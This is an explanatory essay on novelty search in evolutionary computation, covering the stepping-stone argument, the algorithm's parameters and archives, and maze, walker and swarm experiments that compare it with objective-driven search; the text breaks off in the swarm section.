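# Can Novelty Search Find Useful Behaviours Without Being Given an Objective?

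## What it means to search without an objective, and what "useful" can mean

Novelty search is a method of evolutionary computation, which solves problems with algorithms modelled on biological evolution. Most such algorithms keep the candidates that come closest to a goal, but novelty search keeps those that behave least like anything found before. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2008) proposed it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* for problems on which goal-directed search gets stuck. It is the main example of undirected search, usually called "divergent search", in which the selection rule contains no score for any particular task.

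An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidate solutions, often a few hundred, which usually start out random. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, describe the loop shared by all types of evolutionary algorithm: evaluate the candidates, select some as parents, and mutate copies of the parents to make the next generation. The evaluation is normally an objective function, or fitness function, which scores each candidate by how close it comes to a stated goal. The offspring of high scorers replace the low scorers, so scores tend to rise over many generations.

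The standard example is a simulated robot in a maze, which *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes in full. Six rangefinders measure the distance to the nearest wall, and four radar sensors register roughly where the goal lies. A small neural network turns those readings into steering and speed, and the robot has a fixed time to get from the start to the goal. The robot's genotype, which the search varies, encodes the network's connections and their weights. Its behaviour description is a list of numbers that the experimenter has chosen to summarise what the robot does. Here the list is just the two coordinates of the robot's position when time runs out. Its objective score is a constant minus the distance from that position to the goal.

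Both steps lose information. Many different networks leave the robot in the same corner, so they count as the same behaviour. Final positions at the same distance from the goal get the same score, even if one is in a dead end and another is on an open route to the goal. Novelty search selects robots using the behaviour description instead of the score that a goal-directed search uses. It favours robots that end far from the nearest final positions of other robots, both those in the current population and earlier ones stored in an archive.

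### The stepping-stone argument

Suppose a blind alley ends right next to the goal, with a wall in between. Robots that drive into the alley score well and soon fill the population. To do better, a descendant would have to avoid the alley and take a longer route through places that score worse, but selection removes robots that get only part of the way. Researchers call this deception, meaning that raising the objective score leads the search away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley compare it to a finger trap, a woven tube that you can escape only by first pushing your fingers further in. A robot halfway along the longer route is a stepping stone, an intermediate candidate from which the search can reach a valuable one, even if its own score is low.

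David Goldberg, who introduced the term "deception" to the field in 1987, used it to mean that good genetic building blocks do not combine into the best solution. Lehman and Stanley use it more broadly, for any problem on which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the goal in a reasonable time. In this sense, "deceptive" means nearly the same as "hard", except that it also presumes the objective function is the cause. The definition therefore cannot by itself show that hard problems are hard because of their objectives.

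*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) gives the fullest version of the argument that an objective becomes a worse guide as the goal becomes more ambitious. An objective function usually measures how closely something resembles the goal. When the goal is modest, the intermediate steps resemble it too, so the score rises along the way. The more ambitious the goal, the less its precursors resemble it. Humans descend from flatworms, but scoring flatworms on their likeness to humans would have given little sign that they were a step towards us. An engineer who knew the stepping stones could reward each one in a graded series of tasks, and people do this. But it requires close knowledge of the problem, which engineers usually lack when the goal is ambitious.

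The most vivid evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by turning each pixel's position into a shade. Visitors picked the pictures they liked and got mutated offspring. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull in 74 generations, through shapes resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley made six Picbreeder images explicit targets and ran the same algorithm 20 times per image, with ten times the population and up to 30,000 generations. It matched the simplest image in 14 runs, a crescent in 11 and an eye in one. It never matched the other three, including the skull.

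This is good evidence for the negative half of the argument, that likeness to the target was a poor guide to the pictures that lead to it, but weaker evidence for anything more. The skull became a target because someone had already stumbled on it, and Woolley and Stanley concede that a person who set out to breed it again from scratch would have virtually no chance either. Picbreeder also relied on people with taste to select the pictures, whereas novelty search selects using only a distance between lists of numbers.

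Novelty search uses novelty as a proxy for the stepping stones that nobody can name in advance. It rewards any candidate that does something new, and breeds from it. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with the maze robot. The first robots run into a wall and stop. A robot that runs into a different wall earns a reward, however far it is from the goal. Once robots have hit all the walls within easy reach, a robot can only do something new by not hitting a wall straight away. As simple behaviours run out, new ones have to be more complex, until doing something new means getting through the maze.

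NEAT, the algorithm Lehman and Stanley use to evolve their networks, helps simple behaviours come before complex ones because it starts with tiny networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, used networks of fixed structure, and the offspring of their novelty-search populations still soon covered the accessible floor of a maze. So novelty search can spread across behaviours even when the networks don't grow, though the order from simple to complex may depend on that growth.

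Novelty search avoids discarding a stepping stone because it scores badly on an objective. The argument gives no reason to think that a novel candidate is especially likely to be a stepping stone to anything in particular.

### Endless novelties, most of them worthless

Most new behaviours are useless. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge the worry that novelty search might wander forever or amount to trying everything, which would find the solution but only after an enormous amount of computation. They reply that the task domain limits which behaviours are possible. A two-legged robot can move only as its joints and gravity allow, and a maze robot can end up only somewhere on the floor. The number of possible behaviours is therefore limited, even though the number of genotypes is effectively infinite. Doncieux and colleagues, for example, divide their maze into 2,500 squares and count the ones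 that robots reach. If the goal lies in one of those squares, a search that keeps moving into rarely visited squares has a fair chance of reaching it.

The reply depends on the maze's walls limiting where robots can go. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the walls, robots could count as novel just by travelling farther into the empty space outside, and the search hardly ever solved the maze (goal-directed search did no better). They give pattern classification as an example of a task with no physics to limit behaviour. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) repeats the warning that novelty search can get lost in especially large spaces, and proposes that people select promising candidates from its results.

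Lehman and Stanley admit that, even in a closed maze, the reply concerns only the number of novelties, not their worth. Long after a robot has reached the goal, the search can keep producing robots that stop at slightly different points. Each has in a sense acquired a new skill, but to a human observer the result is, in their word, "underwhelming". They leave the gap between complex and interesting behaviour to future research.

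Another complaint is that novelty is itself an objective, since the algorithm maximises a number. Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective in the usual sense specifies a region the search should reach. Novelty favours no fixed region, because a spot that scores high while it is empty scores low once many robots have ended up near it. That seems right, but the experimenter's aims can still influence the search through the choice of behaviour description. Lehman and Stanley chose final position because reaching a place is what matters in a maze.

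### Random search, diversity and curiosity

Drawing networks at random spreads candidates evenly over genotypes but not over behaviours, because so many networks do the same thing. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective*, propose that novelty search behaves in the long run like uniform random search in behaviour space, the set of all possible behaviour descriptions, and they checked this model against a classic experiment. If we could sample that space directly, we could pick a point at random and take a robot that ends there, without needing novelty search. But nobody knows how to turn a chosen point into a network, so the search has to approach an even spread through mutation and selection. If the model is right, the resulting sample contains useful behaviours only in proportion to the share of behaviour space they occupy.

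Goal-directed algorithms have long used methods that keep a population varied while the objective score still guides the search. Fitness sharing, for instance, makes similar candidates compete with one another so that no single type takes over. NEAT has such a method built in, and Lehman and Stanley used NEAT for both novelty search and goal-directed search, so diversity maintenance cannot explain why novelty search nearly always solved their harder maze and goal-directed search almost never did. An algorithm can also add an objective score and a novelty score together. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls this "novelty-augmented optimization" and reserves "pure novelty search" for the version that ignores the objective value, which is the only one of these methods that is undirected.

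In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, the closest idea to novelty search is curiosity. According to *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), the two fields converged on exploration for its own sake because both faced tasks whose rewards were rare or deceptive. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, many of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agent predicts what comes next and earns a reward when the prediction fails. This method measures novelty moment by moment against one agent's model of its world, whereas novelty search has no such model and compares the finished runs of different robots. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a similar distinction about agents rewarded for reaching places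 new to them within their own lifetime. These agents can earn rewards by revisiting places that earlier agents reached, while the archive in novelty search spans the whole of training. Burda and colleagues also showed that curiosity has a weakness of its own in environments with an element of chance, where some prediction error never goes away.

Some methods combine the two ideas. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) predict the next generation's behaviour from the trend in recent generations, and reward candidates that deviate from the prediction.

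### Three claims about usefulness

The claim that novelty search finds useful behaviours can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence. It can mean that the search solves one particular task, that it produces a collection of behaviours that helps with many later tasks, or that the behaviours it finds are a better basis for further search.

The maze is the model case of solving a task. The experimenter has a goal, leaves it out of the selection rule, and finds that the search reaches it anyway. The experimenter still needs the goal to recognise a solution. Lehman and Stanley check every robot against it to know when to stop, and count a robot that finishes within five units of the goal as a solution. Without that check, they could not tell the winner from any other robot that had stopped somewhere new. In a maze the check takes almost no extra computation, because the program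 already has to work out each robot's final position. Where every check takes a laboratory test or an expert's afternoon, leaving the goal out of selection saves much less work than it seems to.

A search can build a repertoire, a collection of behaviours for later use, without any goal. Lehman and Stanley mention an experimenter who wants all the interesting behaviours in a space. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) comes close to this case. It studies devices that compute by feeding signals into a complex dynamical system and reading the response. It uses novelty search to map the range of behaviour such a system can produce, with no task in view, and stores everything the search finds in a database. A repertoire's value becomes clear only on downstream tasks, which are set after the search has ended. Reward-free pre-training in reinforcement learning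 relies on much the same hope, that what is learned without a task will be useful later.

Doncieux and colleagues give a reason to expect novelty search to have some value. If nobody knows which part of behaviour space a later task will require, sampling the whole space evenly minimises the average time to find a solution. This holds only if the space is relevant to the tasks. A robot that spins on the spot can finish facing any direction, so a repertoire that covers every final orientation could still be useless for getting through a maze.

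The claim about further search concerns evolvability, a candidate's capacity to produce offspring with varied behaviours. An evolvable population might be a good place to start a new search even if none of its members solves anything yet. Doncieux and colleagues measured evolvability in a maze, with a robot arm that pushes a ball, and on a toy problem. They made between 1,000 and 5,000 mutated offspring of each candidate and recorded how much of the behaviour space the offspring reached, and how evenly. Candidates from novelty search did better on both measures than candidates from goal-directed or random selection, and the advantage persisted through 1,000 generations. The researchers' explanation is that a candidate survives only if its behaviour is rare at that moment, and usually very different from its parent's, so selection favours lineages that can make large changes in behaviour.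 When they restarted the maze and arm searches from random candidates and froze the record used to measure novelty, evolvability stayed low.

Two earlier studies, one on two-legged walking and one on mazes with narrow corridors, had found instead that goal-directed search produced the more evolvable candidates. Doncieux and colleagues suspect that too few offspring survive the jump in such fragile domains, especially when the population is small (the maze study had 25 candidates). This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also assume, without showing it, that a candidate with varied offspring will adapt faster to a new task.

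Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) revived the claim in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using the Picbreeder skull. They trained a second network to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the standard method of deep learning, and then varied single weights in each network. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight might open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, every such change produced a meaningless distortion. Kumar and colleagues call this a toy domain and say they are not arguing that Picbreeder's way of searching is superior. The missing objective is also only one possible cause of the difference, because in Picbreeder people chose the parents, the networks started small and grew, and evolution was used instead of gradient descent. Woolley and Stanley come closer to isolating the effect of the objective, because their reruns kept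 Picbreeder's algorithm. On the two simplest images, their successful runs produced networks with two to four times as much structure as the originals. But a smaller network is not necessarily easier to vary, and neither study used a novelty score for selection.

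## Running a novelty search step by step

A programmer can turn almost any evolutionary algorithm into a novelty search by replacing the objective score with a novelty score and keeping an archive. Doncieux and colleagues used about the simplest version possible for their maze and robot-arm searches. They started with 100 random networks, bred 200 mutated offspring in every generation, and repeated these steps:

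1. Evaluate: let each new network control the robot for a fixed time.
2. Describe: reduce what happened to a few numbers, such as the robot's final position.
3. Score: compute a novelty score for all 300 candidates, parents included, against one another and the archive.
4. Archive: copy a few of the offspring into the archive.
5. Select: keep the 100 candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
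6. Vary: mutate copies of the survivors to make the next 200 offspring.

Over 1,000 generations, that comes to about 200,000 runs of the robot. The loop has no natural end, so the experimenter stops it when the budget runs out or when a candidate passes a separate check for the goal. Parents must be rescored every generation, because a candidate that was novel ten generations ago may have many neighbours by now.

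### Scoring a candidate

The novelty score of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours among current and archived candidates, and d is the distance between two behaviour descriptions. The candidate's own entry, at distance zero, has to stay out of the list of neighbours.

Suppose k = 3 and robots have so far stopped at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the corners of a square. A new robot that stops in the middle, at (0.5, 0.5), is 0.71 away from every corner, so it scores 0.71. Another robot stops at (4,3). Its three nearest neighbours are (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1), at distances of 3.61, 4.24 and 4.47, so its score is their average, 4.11. If the archive admits any robot that scores above 1.5, only the one at (4,3) gets in. Now suppose three more robots each stop at distance 1 from it. Its score falls to 1, and selection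 starts to favour robots that stop in emptier places.

Lehman and Stanley used squared distances in their maze. On that scale the same two robots would score 0.5 and 17, so a threshold that suits one distance measure is meaningless for another.

### How many neighbours to count

The setting k determines how many robots have to gather at a spot before it stops counting as new. Suppose a robot stops at (4, 3.1), right beside the lone robot at (4,3). With k = 1 it scores only 0.1. With k = 3 it scores 2.69, because two of its three nearest neighbours are at the square. A very small k therefore means that a new area stops scoring well after one visit, while a larger k lets near-copies collect there for a while.

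If k is large enough to include every known behaviour, the score becomes the average distance to all of them. That average is highest at the outer limits of the space, never in a gap between known behaviours, so the search moves towards the edges and neglects gaps in the middle. This pattern should be visible on a plot of final positions.

Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) tested such settings in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*. They ran novelty search with a population of 200 on six mazes, 30 times per maze, for combinations of six values of k and three kinds of archive. A robot could ignore about 30% of the floor on its way to the goal in the easiest maze to explore, and 99.5% in the hardest, which had no outer limit. The researchers counted the runs that solved the maze and measured how evenly the robots' final positions fell across 100 equal regions of the reachable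 space.

Most researchers had copied k = 15 from Lehman and Stanley. Gomes and colleagues found that it was the best value, or not statistically different from the best, whichever archive they used. With an archive, values up to 100 also did well. Without one, only values from 5 to 15 did well, and scoring each robot against the whole population gave the worst results. These results are averages over the six mazes, so the best value for any one maze may differ.

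### What to put in the archive

In Lehman and Stanley's version, a candidate enters the archive if its score exceeds a threshold. Their maze runs started with a threshold of 6.0 on squared distances, which a robot reaches if its 15 nearest neighbours are all about 2.5 units away. The program raises the threshold when many candidates get in and lowers it when none do. A threshold that is far too low fills the archive with near-duplicates and slows down scoring, while one that is far too high leaves the archive almost empty, with little record of the behaviours the search has already found.

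A simpler method is to add a fixed number of candidates to the archive each generation, either the most novel ones or a random sample. Gomes and colleagues found that random samples gave more even exploration at every value of k, and the highest success rates. This may be because, as Lehman and Stanley had suggested earlier, an archive of only the most novel candidates penalises areas that deserve more exploration. Varying the number added per generation between 2 and 14 made no significant difference to success.

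As the archive grows, each nearest-neighbour search takes longer. Lehman and Stanley tried capping the archive at 250 entries, the size of the population, with each new entry overwriting the oldest. The capped search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs and took 38,324 evaluations on average, compared with 39 of 40 runs and 35,109 evaluations without the cap. The difference in evaluations was not significant. They suggest that losing old entries did little harm because the current population may no longer be able to get back to those behaviours. If it can get back to them, a small archive could lead the search to repeat behaviours it had already found. Gomes and colleagues avoided the need for a cap by storing the archive in a data structure that finds neighbours quickly, which made the computational overhead of even large archives almost negligible.

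Some researchers leave out the archive. With k = 5, Gomes and colleagues found no significant difference in success between this version and the best one with an archive, although the comparison with the random archive came fairly close to significance (p = 0.09). The usual argument for an archive is that a search without one will cycle, returning to places it has left because they count as new again. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi (2022) accepts that archives generally help but argues that preventing such backtracking is not a complete or accurate explanation of why. Without an archive, a high average novelty score doesn't prove progress, because the population can score well in areas that earlier generations already covered. A running count of all the cells ever reached is a safer measure of progress.

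### Mutation rate and network size

Gomes and colleagues found that novelty search explored less evenly at higher mutation rates, both with NEAT (correlation −0.96) and with a simpler algorithm that evolves only the weights of a fixed network (−0.88). With NEAT, novelty search solved most mazes at rates between 0.1 and 0.6, while goal-directed search did best between 0.25 and 0.8. Rates of 0.025 and 0.05 were too low for NEAT but suited the simpler algorithm.

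This is partly because very different networks can behave alike, so a large genetic change may not produce a new behaviour. Gomes and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, that a low mutation rate is less risky in novelty search than in goal-directed search. The novelty score keeps changing, so the population does not settle in one place, and small mutations can refine what it already does. If the rate is too high, offspring probably lose the abilities that took their parents to remote places, and the search keeps returning to places that are easy to reach.

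Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search to benefit from networks that start small and grow, as they do in NEAT. In *On Pros and Cons of Evolving Topologies with Novelty Search*, Le Goff, Hart and colleagues compared growing networks with fixed ones of several sizes, in two mazes and on three-legged walking robots. They used a simplified growth method so that NEAT's other features would not affect the result. In the mazes, the growing networks explored at best as evenly as the best fixed network, and they started exploring more slowly than almost all the fixed ones. On the walking robots, they never matched the best fixed network.

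They did stay much simpler, reaching about 15 neurons and 40 connections in the mazes, while the best fixed networks had 24 to 38 neurons and 120 to 368 connections. Larger fixed networks were not always better, since one with 134 neurons explored less evenly than one with 38. In the maze with narrow corridors, a ten-neuron network with feedback connections, which let it use past readings, did far better than one of the same size without them.

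Le Goff and colleagues conclude that novelty search should use fixed networks. This is sensible advice for someone who can try a few sizes, but they compared growing networks with the best of several fixed ones, and nobody knows the best size for a new task in advance. They also didn't tune how fast the networks grew. Gomes and colleagues had found no significant difference between NEAT and a fixed network once each had a suitable mutation rate, so growth seems to be optional.

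### Where the search ends up

Under the model that Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx propose in *Novelty search*, the search samples behaviour space evenly in the long run. Intuitively, robots in sparse parts of that space score higher and leave more offspring than robots in crowded parts, which evens out the crowding.

An invented example shows how much this differs from sampling genotypes at random. Suppose a maze has 100 squares and only one random network in a million reaches the farthest one. Drawing networks at random would take a million tries on average to reach that square, whereas drawing squares at random, if that were possible, would take 100. Visiting every square at least once would take about 519 such draws on average, including 100 to find the last missing square.

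A long-run result doesn't establish how many generations novelty search needs to come close to this ideal. In experiments by Gomes and colleagues, average evenness stayed below about 0.65 for every combination of k and archive, where 1 is perfectly even. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because the measure counts every robot from the start of the run, including the early ones that hardly moved.

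Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, argue that a search with an archive should outperform uniform random sampling. Random samples cluster and leave gaps, while a search with an archive can reject any candidate too close to an existing entry. They describe the ideal archive as an ε-net, in which every point in the space is less than ε from some archived point, so there are no large gaps, and no two archived points are within ε of each other, so there are no near-duplicates.

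In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) claims that simple novelty searches tend towards such a net. On this view, the words "divergent" and "objectiveless" are misleading because the archive as a whole has a target, which is to cover the space with well-separated points, even though no single candidate has one. Wiegand tested this in an unbounded five-dimensional space with k = 3 and an archive threshold of 0.45, using between 2 and 16 parents. In every version with a population, the archive stopped improving its coverage within 500 generations, though it was still adding points. A version that drew its parents directly from the archive took longer to stop improving. Wiegand's explanation is that a separate population can be a poor sample of the archive's outer edge, where new territory begins.

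The experiment supports less than the paper's title claims. Wiegand uses the largest distance between any two points to estimate how well separated they are, but this measures the archive's overall spread, while the definition of separation depends on the smallest distance. Wiegand also computes novelty between genotypes rather than behaviours. That is reasonable for asking whether the search has an implicit aim, but it leaves out the hardest part of novelty search, which is the complicated relation between a network and its behaviour.

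The slowdown is easy to reproduce. Bowman and Grindrod grew an archive of 16-digit binary strings that had to differ from one another in at least four places. It ended with 478 strings, and the last few were the hardest to find. In an unbounded plane, growth slowed because more and more parents came from the crowded interior. Choosing parents only from recent additions sped it up, but when they relied too heavily on the newest entries, the archive developed holes and a ragged edge. Someone whose archive has stopped growing can try favouring recent additions as parents, without relying too heavily on the newest.

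Like the uniform-sampling model, the ε-net does not imply that the search finds anything useful. It ensures that every possible behaviour is close to an archived one, but only as measured by their behaviour descriptions. Two robots that stop a few centimetres apart on opposite sides of a wall have similar descriptions, even though only one of them may have solved the maze.

### Why offspring become more varied

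An even spread might seem to leave selection with nothing more to do, yet the evolvability that Doncieux and colleagues measured stayed high even after the search had reached every part of the space. They computed the coverage and evenness of each candidate's offspring on a grid of cells:

coverage = cells with at least one offspring / all cells

evenness = 1 − JSD(P, Q)

P is the actual distribution of offspring over the cells they reached, Q is an even distribution over the same cells, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Neither number is enough alone. For example, a candidate whose offspring all land in one cell has an evenness of 1, because P and Q are identical when there is only one cell.

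It made little difference whether the archive stored the most novel offspring or random ones. Together, the candidates' offspring covered the accessible cells even where no single candidate's offspring could. The survivors were young, which fits the researchers' explanation that novelty search favours lineages that keep moving.

Results from another undirected method, which rewards candidates for landing outside the region already explored, support this explanation. Evolvability under this method sometimes rose at first, but once candidates reached the borders of the space, the best strategy was to stay there, and evolvability fell. Rewarding exploration therefore does not sustain evolvability unless the behaviour being rewarded keeps changing. Similarly, once goal-directed search had found the goal, the same candidates survived for many generations and their offspring stayed close by.

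How far this matters depends on what "evolvable" means. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) describes work by Ferigo and colleagues, who define evolvability as the average difference in objective score between parents and offspring. They too found that it depends heavily on the algorithm and is not a fixed property of the problem. But a candidate can be evolvable in one sense and not the other. A network so fragile that any mutation sends the robot somewhere else would score very well on coverage and evenness, yet it could be a poor start for a task that requires gradual improvement. To find out, someone would have to give these populations new tasks and measure how quickly they adapt.

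### When every evaluation is expensive

A novelty search can run tens of thousands of evaluations in a simulated maze, but not in chemistry, where one evaluation may mean synthesising a compound and measuring it. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) keeps the novelty score but uses a statistical model to choose which candidates to test.

The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome of an untried input and how uncertain the prediction is. BEACON begins with a small set of random tests, usually 20, and fits the model to the results. Many different functions are compatible with so little data. The program draws one of them at random, treats it as the truth, and searches for the input with the highest novelty score:

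α(x) = (1/k) × [d(g(x), m₁) + … + d(g(x), mₖ)]

Here g(x) is the outcome that the drawn function predicts for input x, and m₁ to mₖ are the k nearest outcomes in the archive. The experimenter tests the one selected input, adds the result to the data, and refits the model. Where the model is uncertain, different draws give very different predictions, so eventually one of them predicts a new outcome there and the program proposes a test. The archive holds the model's smoothed estimates instead of raw measurements, so measurement noise is less likely to be mistaken for novelty.

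Tang and colleagues gave each method 80 to 300 further tests, depending on the problem, and measured coverage. On an artificial problem with two outcomes, where most inputs give similar results and rare results are hard to find, BEACON covered nearly 80% of the cells, while its competitors covered less than about 40%. BEACON also covered the full range of gas uptake in three databases of porous crystals, the largest of which held 98,000 materials. In a maze with a misleading reward, it was the only method that reached the goal in all 20 repeats. The maze controller had only 8 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the neural networks in the earlier maze experiments.

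These are large savings, but they depend on a model that can learn from a few dozen examples. For one set of molecules, each described by 2,133 yes-or-no features, the researchers used a similarity measure designed for chemistry. The crystal tests also provide little evidence about how BEACON compares with ordinary novelty search, because the researchers could not apply the evolutionary versions directly to a fixed list of candidates. Coverage also treats all outcomes alike, so a crystal that stores almost no hydrogen fills a cell just as well as one that stores a great deal. Tang and colleagues point out that users can restrict or weight the range if they know which part matters to them, which brings an aim back into the search.

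### Sharing discoveries between related tasks

Running separate novelty searches on similar problems, such as one robot in several mazes, also wastes evaluations, because each search may rediscover what the others have already found. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) proposes running the searches together, with two additions to the loop.

One addition is repulsion. Before evaluating a new candidate, the program compares its genotype with the average of recent entries in each task's archive and pushes it away from those averages. The push is weaker for candidates that are already far away. The other addition, transfer, gives a candidate bred in one task some probability of being tried in another. The program adjusts these probabilities according to how useful past exchanges have been.

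The same arithmetic as for the 100-square maze gives the possible saving. Suppose two tasks share the same 100 discoveries, and each search samples at random from 100 equally likely places. Run separately, the searches need about 519 evaluations each, or about 1,037 together. If each search covers only half of the places, it needs about 225 evaluations to find its 50 discoveries. Passing each discovery to the other task takes at most one more evaluation, or 100 for all the discoveries, so the total is at most about 550.

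That is a best case, because it assumes that repulsion divides the work perfectly and never drives a search away from something it needs. Repulsion also acts on genotypes, so two searches can stay far apart in genotype space and still find the same behaviours. In tests on artificial problems, mazes, simulated robots and image generation, the method could improve discovery and coverage over the alternatives the researchers tried. As with BEACON, the gain is that the search finds more behaviours for a given budget, and someone still has to find out which are useful.

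## Comparing it with a search that aims at the task

Experimenters can test directly whether novelty search can solve a task by running it alongside a search that aims at the task. They keep the algorithm and the budget the same, change only the score that decides which candidates become parents, and count how often each search succeeds. Novelty search has succeeded far more often in some of these comparisons and shown no advantage in others.

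### Two mazes and a control

Lehman and Stanley drew two mazes for the comparison. In the medium maze, dead ends lead close to the goal, and a robot can only score higher than it would in them by weaving part of the way along a harder route. In the hard maze, the route to the goal passes through places that score much worse than the dead ends. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT 40 times per maze with each kind of score, ending each run when a robot reached the goal or after 250,000 evaluations.

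They also ran NEAT with random selection, which gives every robot a random score. The networks still mutate and grow, but which ones have offspring is random.

In the medium maze, novelty search and goal-directed search both succeeded in all 40 runs. Novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and goal-directed search 56,334, about three times as many. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, goal-directed search in three (a later passage of the paper says four) and random selection in four.

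The random runs show that novelty search did better in the hard maze for more reasons than ignoring a bad score. Random selection ignores the score too, but it used at least 2.25 million evaluations for every success, counting the failed runs, while novelty search used about 42,000.

They also show how useful the objective is. In the medium maze, goal-directed search did far better than chance, so distance to the goal was a useful guide, though slower than novelty. In the hard maze, goal-directed search did no better than chance. A deceptive objective should do worse, but three successes against four for chance are too few to show this.

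Novelty search also used more information than goal-directed search, because it used both coordinates of the final position instead of a single distance. When Lehman and Stanley used the objective score as the behaviour description, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. This suggests that the reward for being different and the fuller description both contribute.

Goal-directed search was a fairly weak baseline here. The mazes are, as *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* puts it, "deceptive by design", and the objective measures straight-line distance, ignoring the walls. An experimenter with a map could instead measure the remaining route around the walls, so that robots in dead ends would no longer score well. Nobody has the equivalent of such a map for an ambitious problem, but somebody has at least part of one for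 many ordinary problems. Using the same settings for both searches may also be unfair, because Gomes, Mariano and Christensen found in their six mazes that goal-directed search with NEAT does best at higher mutation rates than novelty search.

*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) describes a stronger objective-based search to compare with novelty search. The method splits the objective into several smaller ones and picks parents by lexicase selection, which goes through the smaller objectives in random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on each. A candidate that excels at one part of the task can survive even if its overall score is poor. This method solved deceptive problems without any explicit reward for diversity, and different ways of splitting the objective performed about equally well. So if novelty search outperforms a search guided by a single overall score, that doesn't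 necessarily mean it outperforms objective-based search in general.

### Learning to walk

Mazes might be especially suited to novelty search, so Lehman and Stanley repeated the comparison with a simulated two-legged robot. Each hip turns about two axes and each knee about one, and the robot has ball-shaped feet and no torso. Its network's only inputs are two sensors, one for each foot, that detect contact with the ground. A trial ends after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot falls.

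The objective is the squared distance from the start. The behaviour description records where the robot's centre of mass is at each second, which gives 30 numbers. Researchers usually make this task easier by forcing the gait to be symmetrical or rhythmic, but Lehman and Stanley deliberately left out these constraints.

They expected the objective to be deceptive because nearly all early robots fall over. Swinging the legs rhythmically is useful, but if a robot that begins to do this falls sooner than one that just lunges forward, it scores worse and selection removes it.

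Over 50 runs of each method, the best robots walked an average of 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with goal-directed search. The best robot overall walked 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with goal-directed search. Only three of the 50 goal-directed runs produced a robot that walked more than four metres. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the goal-directed runs settled on a gait with fewer than four steps.

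The results of novelty search also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres, compared with 1.04 metres for the search that aimed at the task. Novelty search is therefore more useful than the averages suggest to someone who can do many runs and needs only one good walker, but a single run may well produce a mediocre one.

The walker result is weaker evidence than the hard maze for the value of novelty itself. Lehman and Stanley report no random-selection runs for the walker, and novelty search used 30 numbers per robot while the objective used one. They argue, reasonably, that including the timing of the movement in the objective would have favoured a particular style of walking. But we still don't know how much of the gain came from dropping the objective and how much from telling different gaits apart.

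Walking is not always deceptive. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a simulated humanoid and a different algorithm, which tries many random variations of one network and shifts its weights towards those that earn more reward. Following the reward worked well on the ordinary version of the task. When a trap was added, the humanoid trained with the same algorithm walked into it and got stuck in every run. A mixture of reward and novelty that puts more weight on novelty when progress stalls earned significantly more reward there than novelty search alone. The robots, rewards and algorithms all differ from those of Lehman and Stanley, so it isn't clear why one walking task was deceptive and the other was not. But the contrast suggests that deception depends on the whole set-up, including the algorithm, and not just on the task.

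### Tasks on which novelty alone did not help

When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search solved it in five of 100 runs and goal-directed search in two. The difference is not significant. The goal, dead ends and sensors were unchanged, so the objective was presumably still misleading, but robots could now reach new places just by leaving the maze.

In 2011, Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez reported a similar failure on a task called Tartarus, where they found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for the objective. As Chisholm describes the task, a robot has to move blocks to the edge of an area without knowing at the start where it or the blocks are. A maze robot's result is its final position, but the result in Tartarus depends on where every block ends up, so each additional block multiplies the number of possible results.

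This happened even though the objective was misleading, so a misleading objective doesn't guarantee that novelty search will do better than a search that aims at the task. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) call the task deceptive in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, and report that a weighted sum of novelty and objective scores did better than either alone. In *NOVELEAT*, Dinh and Wilikofsky (2012) report that such a sum worked best with between 40% and 90% of the weight on novelty.

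Both the robot's abilities and the selection rule matter. Chisholm reports the two best results on Tartarus at the time, from a robot that learns about its surroundings and plans ahead. One version searched for plans with an evolutionary algorithm. The other searched exhaustively and scored higher. Both aimed at the task, so in this case better planning made the objective workable.

### Robot swarms

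Gomes and colleagues compared novelty search, goal-directed search and random selection on two tasks for swarms of simulated robots. They used NEAT with a population of 200 and ran each method 30 times per task. They tested every controller in ten simulations with different starting positions, which made it harder for a controller to succeed by luck.

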